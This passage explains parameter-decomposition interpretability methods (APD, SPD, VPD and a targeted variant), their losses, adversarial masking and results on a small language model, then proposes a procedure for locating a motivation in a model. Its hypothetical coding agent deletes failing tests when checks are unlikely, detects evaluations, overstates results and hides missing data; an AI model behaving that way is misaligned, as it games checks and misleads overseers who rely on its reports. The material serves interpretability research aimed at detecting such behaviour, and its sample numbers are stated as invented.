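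The table below compares the two methods on the toy networks. The first two rows give similarity in direction to the true mechanisms and relative length, both ideally 1.

| Toy network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Five inputs in two dimensions | 0.998 and 0.893 | 1.000 and 0.993 |
| Forty inputs in ten dimensions | 0.996 and 0.935 | 1.000 and 1.010 |
| Same networks with an extra identity matrix | Failed | Found the expected parts |
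| Compressed computation, matrix into the neurons | 100 parts, some with a second role | 100 parts, closely matching the network |
| Compressed computation, matrix out of the neurons | 100 parts | 50 parts that act as one |
| 100 functions over two layers | Parts spanning both layers, more of them with two roles | Parts spanning both layers, slightly too strong |
| 102 functions over three layers | Struggled | Parts spanning all three layers |

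The extra identity matrix was a test for feature splitting. It sits in the middle of the network and passes everything through unchanged, so it has one function regardless of the number of inputs. In the five-input network, SPD had 20 subcomponents available for this two-dimensional matrix and used two, both active on nearly every input. Because the identity can be split into two pieces in many ways, these two subcomponents can be interpreted only as a group. The result supports the claim that parts can't multiply indefinitely when they must sum to the network's actual weights, though only in a very simple setting.

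SPD's results on the two-layer and three-layer networks varied with the random starting point, and the researchers could not explain why the parts it found in the two-layer network were slightly too strong.

### What the compressed-computation tests show

APD divided the matrix that carries results out of the 50 neurons into 100 parts, one per function, while SPD treated it as a single mechanism that writes out whatever the neurons have computed. The researchers now think APD was wrong because they chose a poor value for the number of components. They did not know the correct answer beforehand, so the "ground truth" for this matrix depended partly on which method they trusted more.

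One reason to prefer SPD's answer is that its parts more closely match how the network uses each neuron. But when the importance penalty was set too high, SPD also split the matrix into roughly one part per function. SPD's implementation had allowed masks to fall slightly below zero. In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues reported that preventing this largely eliminated the splitting, so a small technical detail had changed how many mechanisms the matrix appeared to contain.

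The toy network may also be less informative than it looks. It was meant to imitate computation in superposition, which works because a network needs only a few of its computations at once. Braun and colleagues suspected from the start that their network's solution did not depend on this sparsity as much as it should, so they used the term "compressed computation" to keep the two ideas distinct. Their experiments on the question were inconclusive. In 2025, Bhagat and colleagues, one of whom had worked on APD, published a post titled *Compressed computation is (probably) not computation in superposition*. If that is right, the tests still show that the methods can separate functions that share neurons, but are only weak evidence that the methods could disentangle the overlapping circuits that many researchers expect in language models.

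### VPD: masks chosen to do damage

Random masks can reveal problems that occur under many combinations of subcomponents, but they can miss problems that occur under only a few. Suppose the output breaks only when 20 particular subcomponents are absent and 20 others are present. If a coin flip decided whether each subcomponent was present, this combination would come up about once in a trillion draws. When Bushnaq and colleagues moved from toy networks to language models, they found that decompositions trained on random masks alone had weaknesses that a deliberate search could expose, and VPD adds that search to training.

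VPD keeps the subcomponents and the range of masks from g to 1, but uses a single eight-layer transformer to predict all the importances together. The transformer takes in the activations that enter all 24 weight matrices at every position in the text, and outputs a value of g for each subcomponent at each position. A rough count from its dimensions gives over 500 million weights, many times more than the model under study. A predictor this powerful would be worrying in a sparse autoencoder, where it might find concepts that the model does not represent. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues argued that this concern applies less to parameter decomposition, where ablations directly test the predictions.

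The total loss in the published language-model run was

L_VPD = 0.5·L_adversarial + 0.5·L_stochastic + 0.0002·L_importance + 0.0001·L_frequency + 10⁷·L_Δ.

The sizes of the coefficients say little about the relative weight of the terms, because the terms have very different scales.

Both reconstruction losses compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after masking. For a batch of B texts x₁, …, x_B,

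L_reconstruction = (1/B) Σ_b D( f(x_b | W), f(x_b | W′(m)) ),

where D is the KL divergence. The masks differ from one token position to the next, so the model in effect runs with different weights at each position. For L_stochastic, the numbers r that set the masks are random, and they apply to a random selection of the weight matrices while the rest stay intact. This covers ablations of single matrices as well as of the whole model. The loss stops training from stalling early on, and from improving the worst case at the expense of the average one.

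L_adversarial is the same quantity at the most damaging masks that an optimiser can find:

L_adversarial = max over r of L_reconstruction.

The optimiser computes which changes to r would increase the error, takes a step in that direction and clips r to the range from 0 to 1. It can't change the mask of a subcomponent with g = 1, which is fixed at 1. It makes three such updates per training step and keeps its values of r for the next batch, which saves computation and lets it build on earlier updates. Meanwhile, training adjusts the decomposition to reduce the error that the optimiser causes. Together, these two processes stop a method from mislabelling parts that matter only alongside unusual combinations of other parts. But an optimiser that keeps its old values can get stuck, so the researchers evaluate the finished decomposition with a new search that takes more steps.

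The importance penalty prevents the decomposition from labelling everything important. Over a batch with T token positions per text, it is

L_importance = (1/BT) Σ g^p,

summed over all texts, positions and subcomponents. The exponent p falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, a subcomponent with g = 0.1 costs only 0.01, which makes the early search easier. At p = 0.4 it costs about 0.4, so the penalty comes closer to counting every subcomponent whose importance is above zero. The coefficient on this penalty needs careful tuning. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model poorly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. The number of parts that a model "needs" therefore depends partly on how much error the researchers will accept.

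A rank-one piece can still hide two mechanisms. Suppose one circuit reads direction v and writes direction u, while an unrelated circuit reads direction w and also writes u. Their sum reads v + w and writes u, so it is still a rank-one matrix. If the model never needs both circuits at the same position, the importance penalty is equally high whether they are merged or separate. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such mergers in some decompositions, where a subcomponent had one role when the activations pointed along its reading direction and an unrelated role when they pointed against it. They therefore added a frequency penalty:

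L_frequency = (1/BT) Σ g^p · log₂(1 + S_c),

where S_c is the total of g^p for subcomponent c over the whole batch. Take a batch of 1,024 positions. One subcomponent with g = 1 at 512 of them costs about 4.5. Two subcomponents with g = 1 at 256 positions each cost about 4.0 together, although the importance penalty is the same in both cases. The frequency penalty thus rewards splitting a merged piece, and it weighs most heavily on whatever the model uses most often.

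The researchers' theoretical reason for the logarithm is that a frequently used part has to be specified more precisely to keep the overall error low. They also say that they chose it largely by trial and error, and that there is no principled general measure of a subcomponent's simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in the SPD paper that the importance penalty is biased towards mechanisms that sit in one layer, since a mechanism spread over many matrices needs at least one subcomponent in each and is penalised for every one.

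The last term of VPD concerns the residual, which is whatever the subcomponents leave out of a weight matrix:

Δ = W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ.

Counting the residual Δ as an extra part makes the sum exact, whereas in SPD it was only approximate. But Δ can have any rank, so it could contain much of the network's computation. To guard against this, VPD fixes Δ's importance at 0, which allows both the random and the adversarial masks to remove any amount of it. Because these tests are imperfect, the loss L_Δ also keeps Δ small by penalising the average of its squared entries.

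### How much robustness to demand

Requiring the output to survive every combination of removals may be too strict. Bushnaq and colleagues argue this using theoretical models of networks with more circuits than neurons. In these models, circuits that are not in use on an input still add a little interference, which is harmless because it mostly cancels out. For example, there might be 100 such circuits, half of which add 0.1 to some output while the other half subtract 0.1. With all of them present the total is zero, and random masks typically shift it by about 0.3. An adversary that removes only the subtracting circuits shifts it by 5. This error is as large as the one from the cancelling pair, even though none of these circuits has a real role in producing the output. A method that required the output to survive this attack would have to label all 100 as important.

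To limit how closely the adversary can tailor its masks to a particular text, the researchers make it use the same values of r for every text in a batch during evaluation. Interference differs between texts, so masks that exploit it in one text will rarely have much effect in another. A systematic flaw, such as a pair of parts that always cancel, would still show up in many texts at once. The researchers concede that circuits that contribute only interference do affect the output slightly, so an account that leaves them out is mostly but not entirely faithful.

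The test is also stricter than necessary for mechanisms made of several rank-one pieces, because it can remove one piece and leave the others even when nobody would want to remove them separately.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't have a fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest judging it by the ablations that someone would actually make. To erase some of a model's knowledge of biology, for instance, someone would remove subcomponents that matter in biological contexts, and the model should then behave as before on everything else. This removal is very unlikely to match the interference in an unrelated text, and if it did, it would only damage the model's behavior on that text. Ablating a suspected motivation would be similar, because the same subcomponents would be removed across many prompts. On the small language model, their decomposition withstood a short adversarial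 search but not a long one, and they think substantially more robustness is achievable.

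## What the decomposition of a small language model found

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the attention and MLP layers of a small language model, which contain 28 million of its 67 million weights. They trained the model on about 52 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text that includes scientific papers and code. They trained it only to predict the next token and never rewarded it for completing tasks, so there is little reason to expect it to have a drive such as apparent-success-seeking. The study can only test whether decomposition produces parts good enough for someone to look for such a drive in another model.

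VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. After training, 9,972 were still in use, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At a typical token position, about 205 had an importance above zero.

| Layer | Subcomponents allotted | Still in use | Needed per token position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
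| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Whole model | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

This comes to eight or nine subcomponents per matrix at each position, whereas singular value decomposition would generally need 768 pieces to rebuild one of these matrices. Each subcomponent takes at most 3,840 numbers to specify, so the ones needed at a typical position together contain less than 3% as many numbers as the 24 matrices.

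### How well the parts reproduce the model

A short list of parts is useful only if those parts account for the model's predictions. To check this, the team ran the model with different masks and measured its cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The intact model's loss is 2.71, which corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 6.7% for the correct token. A loss of 2.99 corresponds to 5.0%.

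Differences in loss are hard to judge because loss falls quickly early in a model's training and very slowly later. The team therefore converted each loss into "pretraining compute recovered", the share of total training compute the model had used when its own loss was at that level. For example, the model had a loss of 2.99 after about 9,400 of its 100,000 training steps, so a loss of 2.99 corresponds to 9.4% of pretraining compute recovered.

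| What the team ran | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The intact model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

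Every row except the first leaves out the residual, the part of the weights that the subcomponents don't cover. With every subcomponent kept, the loss is 2.72, so very little of the model is in the residual. The rows below that one test the importances. Removing the supposedly unneeded subcomponents raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so they do have some effect. Random masks raise it less because they leave the unneeded subcomponents at half strength on average.

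Bushnaq and colleagues note that the autoencoder with 16 million units recovered only about 10% of GPT-4's training compute, despite replacing only one layer. VPD recovers between 8% and 27% when it masks a whole model. The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge, because it assumes that the two models' training was about equally compute-efficient. A given rise in loss also corresponds to a larger share of compute where the learning curve is flat.

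An average loss can also hide a decomposition's failure to capture a rare disposition. If the disposition affects one token in 10,000, and missing it raises the loss on those tokens by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.001. Someone looking for a motivation would therefore have to measure reconstruction in the situations that bring it out.

Unlike the masks in the table, adversarial masks are chosen to do as much damage as the importances allow. After 20 steps of searching for such masks, the KL divergence from the intact model was 0.83, about the effect of swapping probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 between "her" and "his". The divergence was 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the 160-step and 320-step searches made the output worse than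 uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues note that deleting all of the model's weight matrices gives a divergence of about 67.

Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore matter a great deal. This is a particular risk for researchers who use a computer to search for the ablation that most changes a model's choices. That search resembles the adversary's, so they could mistake a flaw in the decomposition for a motivation.

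The adversarial training helped. A decomposition trained without it, but with otherwise identical settings, did much worse when the masks removed nearly all of the unimportant parts.

### Comparison with transcoders

Any decomposition can reproduce a model better by using more parts at once, so a comparison of methods has to account for both accuracy and the number of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with ordinary transcoders, which handle one layer each, and with cross-layer transcoders, whose units can write to several layers. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the loss rose. For a given number of active parts, the loss rose less with VPD, whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP layer, or all the numbers those parts contain.

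However, VPD trains its parts to preserve the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally learn to reproduce activations at each layer. When the team retrained the transcoders to preserve the final output, VPD's advantage disappeared. In one setting, transcoders with 16 active units per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

The retrained transcoders had a different weakness. Errors from a transcoder in an early layer change the activations that reach later layers. The team trained some transcoders on these altered activations, some on the activations of the intact model, and some with only one MLP layer replaced at a time. All three kinds did well under the conditions they were trained in and worse under others. The table gives the rise in loss for the ordinary transcoders and for VPD.

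| Method | Same conditions as in training | Different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained on the intact model's activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with one layer replaced at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The team concludes that a transcoder trained on altered activations learns to cancel the errors of earlier transcoders as well as to replicate the MLP layer's function. VPD has less room to do this because its masked model is still the original network with some weights removed. But VPD is also trained on many varied partial ablations, some of which resemble these tests, so its stability may come partly from that training. Stability still matters for work on motivations, because ablating a component always puts the model in a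 condition it did not encounter in its own training.

### What the parts respond to

Many subcomponents are active on recognisable kinds of text. In the second layer's attention, one responds to the word "it", one to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and one to words for times and places such as "December" and "South". Another responds to the titles and introductions of texts, particularly scientific papers. Every query and key subcomponent in that layer has weights in more than one attention head. The team treats this as only weak evidence that the computations themselves span multiple heads, and follows up with ablations.

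The team used a test called intruder detection to compare the interpretability of VPD's subcomponents with that of transcoder units. A language model is given several excerpts on which a subcomponent or unit is active and one on which it isn't, and has to pick out the inactive one. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the task is easier the more the other excerpts have in common. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as conventionally trained transcoders and better than transcoders trained to preserve the final output. These scores ignore importances below 0.1, and VPD scored much lower when they were included. The team justifies ignoring them because they hardly affect reconstruction, and the losses of 2.94 and 2.95 in the table of masks support this.

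The test shows that a part's inputs have something in common, but not what the part does. Another language model wrote short labels for the subcomponents, each based on up to 30 excerpts, and some labels missed the main pattern. For example, two query subcomponents tend to be active just after the first token of a text, which their labels don't mention. A part that serves a motivation might be even harder to label, because its excerpts might share a type of situation rather than a type of word, and the 41-token excerpts used for labeling might be too short to show the situation.

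### Splitting and stability

To test whether VPD splits features, which would make it use more subcomponents whenever more were available, the team ran it with half, one, two and four times the original number. In every case, between 6,500 and 7,000 remained in use, and both reconstruction and the number needed per token stayed about the same. (The count is lower than 9,972 because here the team counted only subcomponents that were active at least once per million tokens.) With transcoders, almost every added unit was used as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 units. VPD's stable count is good evidence that the number of subcomponents it uses depends on the model and not on how many are available. The team saw the same pattern in every other model it decomposed with VPD, all of them toy models or small language models.

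A further check for splitting is less convincing. The team counted two parts from different runs as a match if their writing directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. For ordinary transcoders, 57.0% of the units in the smaller dictionary had more than one match in the larger one, which suggests that the larger one had split them. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest. But VPD's runs don't resemble each other closely, so the low figure may partly reflect subcomponents that had no match at all.

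Another concern is that the decomposition varied between runs. The team repeated it with the same settings but different random starting points, and looked for each subcomponent's closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions, compared with about 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. Conventionally trained transcoders agreed much better, at 0.81 for the ordinary kind and 0.61 for the cross-layer kind, while transcoders trained to preserve the final output scored 0.44 and 0.35, respectively. For whole subcomponents, which combine a reading and a writing direction, VPD's average was only 0.28.

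Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these figures. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions rather than one correct list of mechanisms. If so, a component that seemed responsible for a motivation in one run might have no single counterpart in the next. A researcher could still check whether ablating the best candidates from each run changes the model's behaviour in the same way.

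### Tracing one prediction

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To trace how the model's subcomponents produce this prediction, the team built an attribution graph, in which each node is a subcomponent at a particular token position and each link shows how strongly one node influences another.

Even a simple prompt involves hundreds of subcomponents, because the ordinary importances cover every prediction at every position. The team therefore pruned the list to the parts that matter for "her":

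1. The trained importance network lists the subcomponents that the model needs at each position in the prompt. All others keep an importance of zero.
2. An optimiser adjusts the importances of the listed subcomponents, while the subcomponents themselves stay the same. It minimises −ln p, where p is the probability of "her" after "lost", plus a penalty on the importances.
3. As in VPD's own training, the optimiser has to cope with random and adversarial masks, so a part can drop out only if "her" remains likely under both.
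4. After 2,000 steps, the subcomponents that still have an importance above zero become the nodes of the graph.

The strength of each link is the attribution

attribution = (∂a_target / ∂a_source)* · a_source · g_source.

Here a is a subcomponent's activation, the dot product of its reading direction with the activations that enter its matrix, and g is its importance. The derivative is the rate at which the target's activation would change as the source's changes. The asterisk means the calculation blocks every route through other subcomponents, so only direct influence counts. For example, if a change of 1 in the source's activation directly changes the target's by 0.5, and the source has an activation of 4 and an importance of 1, the attribution is 2.

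The resulting graph has 150 subcomponents. Its strongest link to "her" comes from an output subcomponent in the fourth layer's attention. Removing this subcomponent from the intact model made "his" the most likely word. Tracing its inputs backwards leads to a value subcomponent at "princess", then to two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP, and finally to the vector for "princess". This pathway carries the signal of femaleness forward. Its query and key subcomponents are active on almost every token, so they do not seem to pick out female nouns specifically. Even the most influential subcomponents can have several roles. For example, one of the two in the MLP is also active on female names, on other text about women and in various unrelated contexts, some of them scientific.

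The next strongest link comes from the third layer's MLP, in the pathway that detects the verb. The subcomponent that detects it uses context. In "I'd like to do something like this", its importance is 1 on the first "like", which is a verb, and 0 on the second, which isn't.

### A circuit of six parts

The team then repeated the pruning without random or adversarial masks, so the optimiser only had to find subcomponents that would produce "her" when everything else was removed. Six were enough, and they correspond almost exactly to the most influential ones in the larger graph. Four carry the signal of femaleness and two detect the verb. The table gives the probability of "her" when different masks are applied to the subcomponents outside each graph.

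| Masks applied to the other parts | Graph of 150 | Graph of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All removed completely | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

With everything else removed, the six parts give "her" a higher probability than the intact model does. The same six parts also give "her" a probability of 0.895 after "The lady lost". These results don't establish that the six parts are the model's circuit for choosing the pronoun, or that the rest of the model only gets in the way, because four steps of adversarial search push the probability of "her" below 0.0005. Pruning with random masks did not solve the problem either. It left 14 subcomponents, and the probability again fell below 0.0005.

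This is partly because the model also contains pathways that favour other words. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the six parts can't suppress these pathways, so other parts must do it. Removing everything else also removes the competing pathways, so the pruned model strongly predicts "her". The pruning loss encourages this because it rewards making "her" as likely as possible rather than matching the intact model's probability of 0.586. The team describes an alternative loss that compares the pruned model's whole set of next-token probabilities with the intact model's. This seems better for finding out how a model normally behaves.

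The 150-subcomponent graph is more faithful but still incomplete, since adversarial masks reduce the probability of "her" to 0.443. It might also include subcomponents that matter only because the adversary can tailor its masks to this one prompt. To limit this, the team let the adversary control only the subcomponents the model needed somewhere in the prompt, and gave the rest random masks. They think all 150 probably play some role, since the optimiser would otherwise have dropped them, but they don't try to explain the whole graph.

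The same test with "The prince lost" gave a graph of 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the princess graph at the same positions. Pruning without an adversary again left six subcomponents, which were enough to predict "his". When the team ran the princess prompt through these six instead of its own six, the model also predicted "his". The team takes this as a sign that "his" is the default unless something in the text contradicts it.

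A search for a motivation could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that, with the rest of the network switched off, six subcomponents make a coding agent delete a failing test. This would show that the network contains a route to deletion, but not that the agent normally uses it or is even inclined to delete tests, because the search may have switched off whatever usually makes the agent attempt a repair. One warning sign would be that the six subcomponents delete tests more consistently than the whole agent does. Bushnaq and colleagues found that graphs pruned without an adversary often scored close to 100% on their task, well above the model itself. They suspect that much of the published work on circuits has this problem, since most of that work tests circuits without an adversary.

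The evidence is stronger for the fourth layer's output subcomponent than for the six-part circuit as a whole, because removing the subcomponent changed the pronoun while the rest of the model was still running. An experiment on a motivation would similarly need to remove the candidate from an otherwise intact model.

### Closing a bracket

Given the text "< u , v", which has an open angle bracket, the model assigns ">" a probability of 0.547 as the next token. The adversarially pruned graph for this prediction has 158 subcomponents. Its two strongest links to ">" come from MLP subcomponents in the third and fourth layers. Removing the one in the third layer from the intact model lowers the probability to 0.243, removing the one in the fourth lowers it to 0.158, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then favours other closing symbols, such as ")". It still seems to detect that something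 needs closing, but no longer which symbol was opened. An experimenter would hope to see a similarly selective change after ablating a component relevant to motivation.

The case also shows how a circuit can be misleading when the rest of the model is switched off. Removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents at "v" from the intact model reduced the probability of ">" to 0.015, so the model depends heavily on them. The team then removed the same subcomponents from the graph. With everything outside the graph switched off, the probability stayed at about 1.000, as if they had no role. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the result in the intact model.

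Ablation in the intact model can mislead too. In the fourth layer, removing all but one of the graph's attention output subcomponents only lowers the probability from 0.547 to 0.498, while removing the remaining one essentially destroys the prediction. That subcomponent has strong links to many later parts, and the team thinks it probably sets the usual size of the activations without doing anything specific to brackets. A part like this could look essential to a motivation because removing it stops the behaviour, even though removing it would also disrupt almost anything else the model does.

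Several subcomponents in the bracket graph appear to form a single mechanism. One value subcomponent in the second layer and two in the third all respond mainly to left angle brackets, and the team's grouping procedure put them in the same component. The procedure looks for the grouping with the lowest cost

cost = Σ_i s_i · (log₂ k + α·r_i),

where k is the number of components, s_i is the number of positions at which component i is needed, r_i is the number of subcomponents in it, and α is a weight that the researchers choose. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to pick out one component from the list. Merging two subcomponents that the model always needs together saves bits because the list of needed components gets shorter. Merging two that it rarely needs together adds to the cost, because every use of one then brings in the other as well.

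The grouping is the least developed part of the study. The team did not tune α carefully and mostly worked with single subcomponents, which were usually interpretable on their own. The procedure also counts only how often the model needs subcomponents at the same token position, so it would tend to miss a mechanism whose subcomponents act at different positions. A motivation might work this way if some subcomponents detected early in the prompt that nobody would check the tests, and others used that information many tokens later.

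### What attribution graphs leave out

Bushnaq and colleagues stress that an attribution graph doesn't fully describe the computation. Nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. A link reduces the relationship between a source part and a target part to one number, measured on one prompt, and doesn't describe how the target would respond to a large change in the source. The number can also be wrong, because a derivative can miss the effect of removing a part. APD's gradient attributions could be wrong for the same reason.

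For motivations, the missing relationship may be the most interesting part. The coding agent that wants reward deletes the test when the chance of a check is below 0.4 and attempts a repair when it is above. An attribution graph for a prompt with a low chance of a check might show that the part representing this chance influences the decision, but it would not show the threshold or what the agent would do at a chance of 0.7. Finding these would require running more prompts or working out the function that connects the two parts.

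Such functions are hard to work out because MLP neurons respond nonlinearly to the combined contributions of many subcomponents. The team argues that unrelated circuits should interact little, since a network whose circuits disrupted one another would make worse predictions. As a preliminary check, they estimated how often two subcomponents in an MLP layer's first matrix make large contributions to the same neurons at the same position. In the first layer, many strong interactions were between subcomponents of the same component or involved a small set of subcomponents that interact with almost all the others. The team calls the measure crude, and it does not show how much these interactions affect the model's output.

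## Picking out and testing the components behind a motivation

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used parameter decomposition to isolate a motivation. The tools for such a study exist, but researchers have used them on pronouns, brackets, style sheets and emoticons. The procedure below combines those published methods, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

The nearest precedent is *SVD and VPD* (2026), an unreviewed blog post by the pseudonymous bigsnarfdude. The author ran VPD on ten MLP matrices of a 13-billion-parameter model to find the parts behind an "authority register", which is closer to a style than a motivation. In three of the later matrices, the number of subcomponents needed per token fell from about 60 to five or fewer. In an early matrix, at the layer where the author had located the register, it rose from 59 to 93. The author concludes that training installed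 the register there through many parts at once. But the high count could just mean the decomposition was unfinished, since the run stopped after 11,800 of 50,000 planned steps and each matrix had only 128 subcomponents, far too few to rebuild a matrix with thousands of rows and columns. The post also reports no ablation that changed the model's behaviour.

### The steps

1. Choose situations in which two candidate motivations call for different actions.
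2. Add matched controls, which share an ability, a belief or a surface feature with those situations but don't set the two motivations against each other.
3. Decompose the model on all of these inputs, and compare each subcomponent's causal importance at the deciding token, where the model commits itself to an action.
4. Prune the candidates with adversarial masks, so that the remaining parts still produce the choice when an optimiser tampers with the others.
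5. Group the survivors into components.
6. Use the components to predict what the model will do in situations that played no part in finding them.
7. Ablate or edit the components, and measure the model's abilities and beliefs as well as its choices.

Steps 3, 4, 5 and 7 use methods that Bushnaq and colleagues tried on their small language model. The others are ordinary experimental design.

The deciding token may be hard to find. If a coding agent writes "I will now" and then either "fix" or "delete", the word after "now" is the obvious place to look, but real transcripts may have no such point. The forum post *Does reward hacking work via large rare behavior changes* discusses whether a model that has learned to cheat its grader differs from the original model slightly at every token or greatly at a few. In its example, a model notes that the unit tests are still failing and decides to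 remove all their assertions. If the learned behaviour is many small shifts, a comparison at one token will miss most of it, and researchers would have to compare importances over whole passages.

Causal importance also doesn't show which action a part favours. VPD requires the masked model to match all of the intact model's next-token probabilities, so if the agent gives "delete" a probability of 0.7 and "fix" 0.3, the parts that favour fixing can be as important as the parts that favour deletion. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ablate each part and see which probability rises.

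### Four suspects in the failing-test case

Take the agent that can either try to repair a program or delete the test that exposes its bug. Suppose researchers suspect it wants to appear successful. Four subcomponents have high importance whenever it deletes the test without being asked. The table gives their importances at the deciding token in that situation and in four comparisons. All the numbers are invented.

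| What the subcomponent really does | Deletes failing test unasked | Lists failing tests when asked | Deletes obsolete test on request | Deletes failing test, no sign of an evaluation | Overstates results in a written report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices a failing test | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Knows how to delete a test | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Detects an evaluation | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
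| Favours apparent success | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The situation in the first column can't tell the candidate components apart, because an agent that deletes a failing test has to both notice the test and know how to delete it. Asking the agent to list the failing tests identifies the component it uses to notice them, since it needs that component to answer honestly too. Asking it to delete an obsolete test identifies the component it uses to delete tests.

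The evaluation detector needs a different kind of control, one that keeps the conflict and the stated chance of a check but removes signs of an evaluation, such as a file path with "benchmark" in it. If the agent still deletes the test and the detector is no longer needed, the detector was responding to those signs. An evaluation in which nothing fails is a less safe control, because recognising the evaluation might not change what the agent writes next, so the detector's importance could be zero even if it is active.

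A component that represents the belief that nobody will look at the result could pass every control in the table, because it could matter for the deletion and the overstated report but not for the two requests. Asking the agent "How likely is it that someone will check the test files?" could distinguish this component from one that favours apparent success. The agent would need the belief component to answer, while the component that favours apparent success should matter little.

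A control can also be too strict. Suppose the researchers made the test files read-only and discarded every subcomponent that was still important when the agent attempted a repair. An agent that wants to appear successful also has a reason to attempt the repair, so this control might discard the subcomponents behind the motivation along with those that detect failures.

None of this separates wanting to appear successful from wanting reward, so researchers also need the two situations in which these motivations conflict. A component for apparent success should push towards deletion when an automatic check sets the reward and nobody sees the result, and towards repair when a person checks only after the reward is final. This reversal would be strong evidence, because a component behind a habit of deleting tests would push the same way in both situations.

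If a decomposition has 10,000 subcomponents and 1% of the irrelevant ones pass the comparison by chance, about 100 false positives will remain. Step 6 therefore needs new situations, preferably ones in which the same motivation leads to a different action. For the coding agent, researchers could record a prediction of whether each summary of an unfinished experiment will hide the missing results, based only on the component's importance early in the summary, and then let the agent finish writing it.

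### Decomposing only what the chosen inputs use

Most of a model's parts have nothing to do with failing tests, so decomposing all of them for this purpose would waste effort. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) presents a version of VPD that recovers only the parts a model uses on chosen inputs, called the target data.

Running VPD on the target data alone doesn't work. Take the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), and let (1, 0) be the only target input, with the correct output (2, 0). A part with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) produces this output, but so does a part with rows (2, 7) and (0, 0), because the 7 has no effect when the second number of the input is zero. Removing the part with the 7 from the model would needlessly change the output for (0, 1) from (0, 3) to (-7, 3).

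Targeted decomposition therefore trains on two streams of text, the target data and a sample of the model's ordinary training data. It writes each weight matrix as

W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ + m_Δ (W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ),

where the last term is VPD's residual, which here serves as a high-rank catch-all for everything the target data doesn't use. On target data, an adversary can remove any fraction of it, which forces the subcomponents to produce the output by themselves. On other data, it always stays in place.

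The importance penalty counts subcomponents on both streams but never counts the catch-all. In the example, if the subcomponent is the part with the 7, the catch-all has rows (0, −7) and (0, 3), and gives (−7, 3) on the ordinary input (0, 1). The correct output is (0, 3), so the model needs the subcomponent on this input too, which raises the penalty. If the subcomponent is the part without the 7, the catch-all alone gives (0, 3). Training therefore favours parts that interfere with other inputs as little as possible.

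On the toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, the method was given three of the 100 inputs as a target and found exactly three mechanisms, as expected. It needed as few as five subcomponent slots per matrix instead of at least 100, and about 500 training steps instead of 2,500.

Vigouroux and Sharkey used two target prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", on the four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. The model continues these with "np" and "pd", as Python programmers conventionally do. Two runs from different random starting points agreed much better than two full decompositions do, especially in their reading directions, although two short prompts also leave less room for disagreement. Of the decomposition's 77 subcomponents, 69 closely matched parts from separate decompositions of the single prompts: 18 from numpy only, 19 from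 pandas only, and 32 from both.

A broader target was CSS, the language for styling web pages. The method used about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and returned 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 for the whole model. A model made only of these 1,638 had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. On English, it tended to predict "the" repeatedly.

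Removing the ability to write CSS was harder, because the model also uses many of the 1,638 subcomponents for other text. The researchers had to shortlist those that were often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Ablating such subcomponents one at a time made the model's predictions worse for CSS and left them unchanged for other languages.

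The strongest results come from a twelve-layer model with 85 million weights outside its token tables. In this model, the numpy and pandas prompts yielded 248 subcomponents. Ablating the subcomponents specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. Subcomponents from the naive method, which trains only on the target prompts, all caused heavy side effects when ablated.

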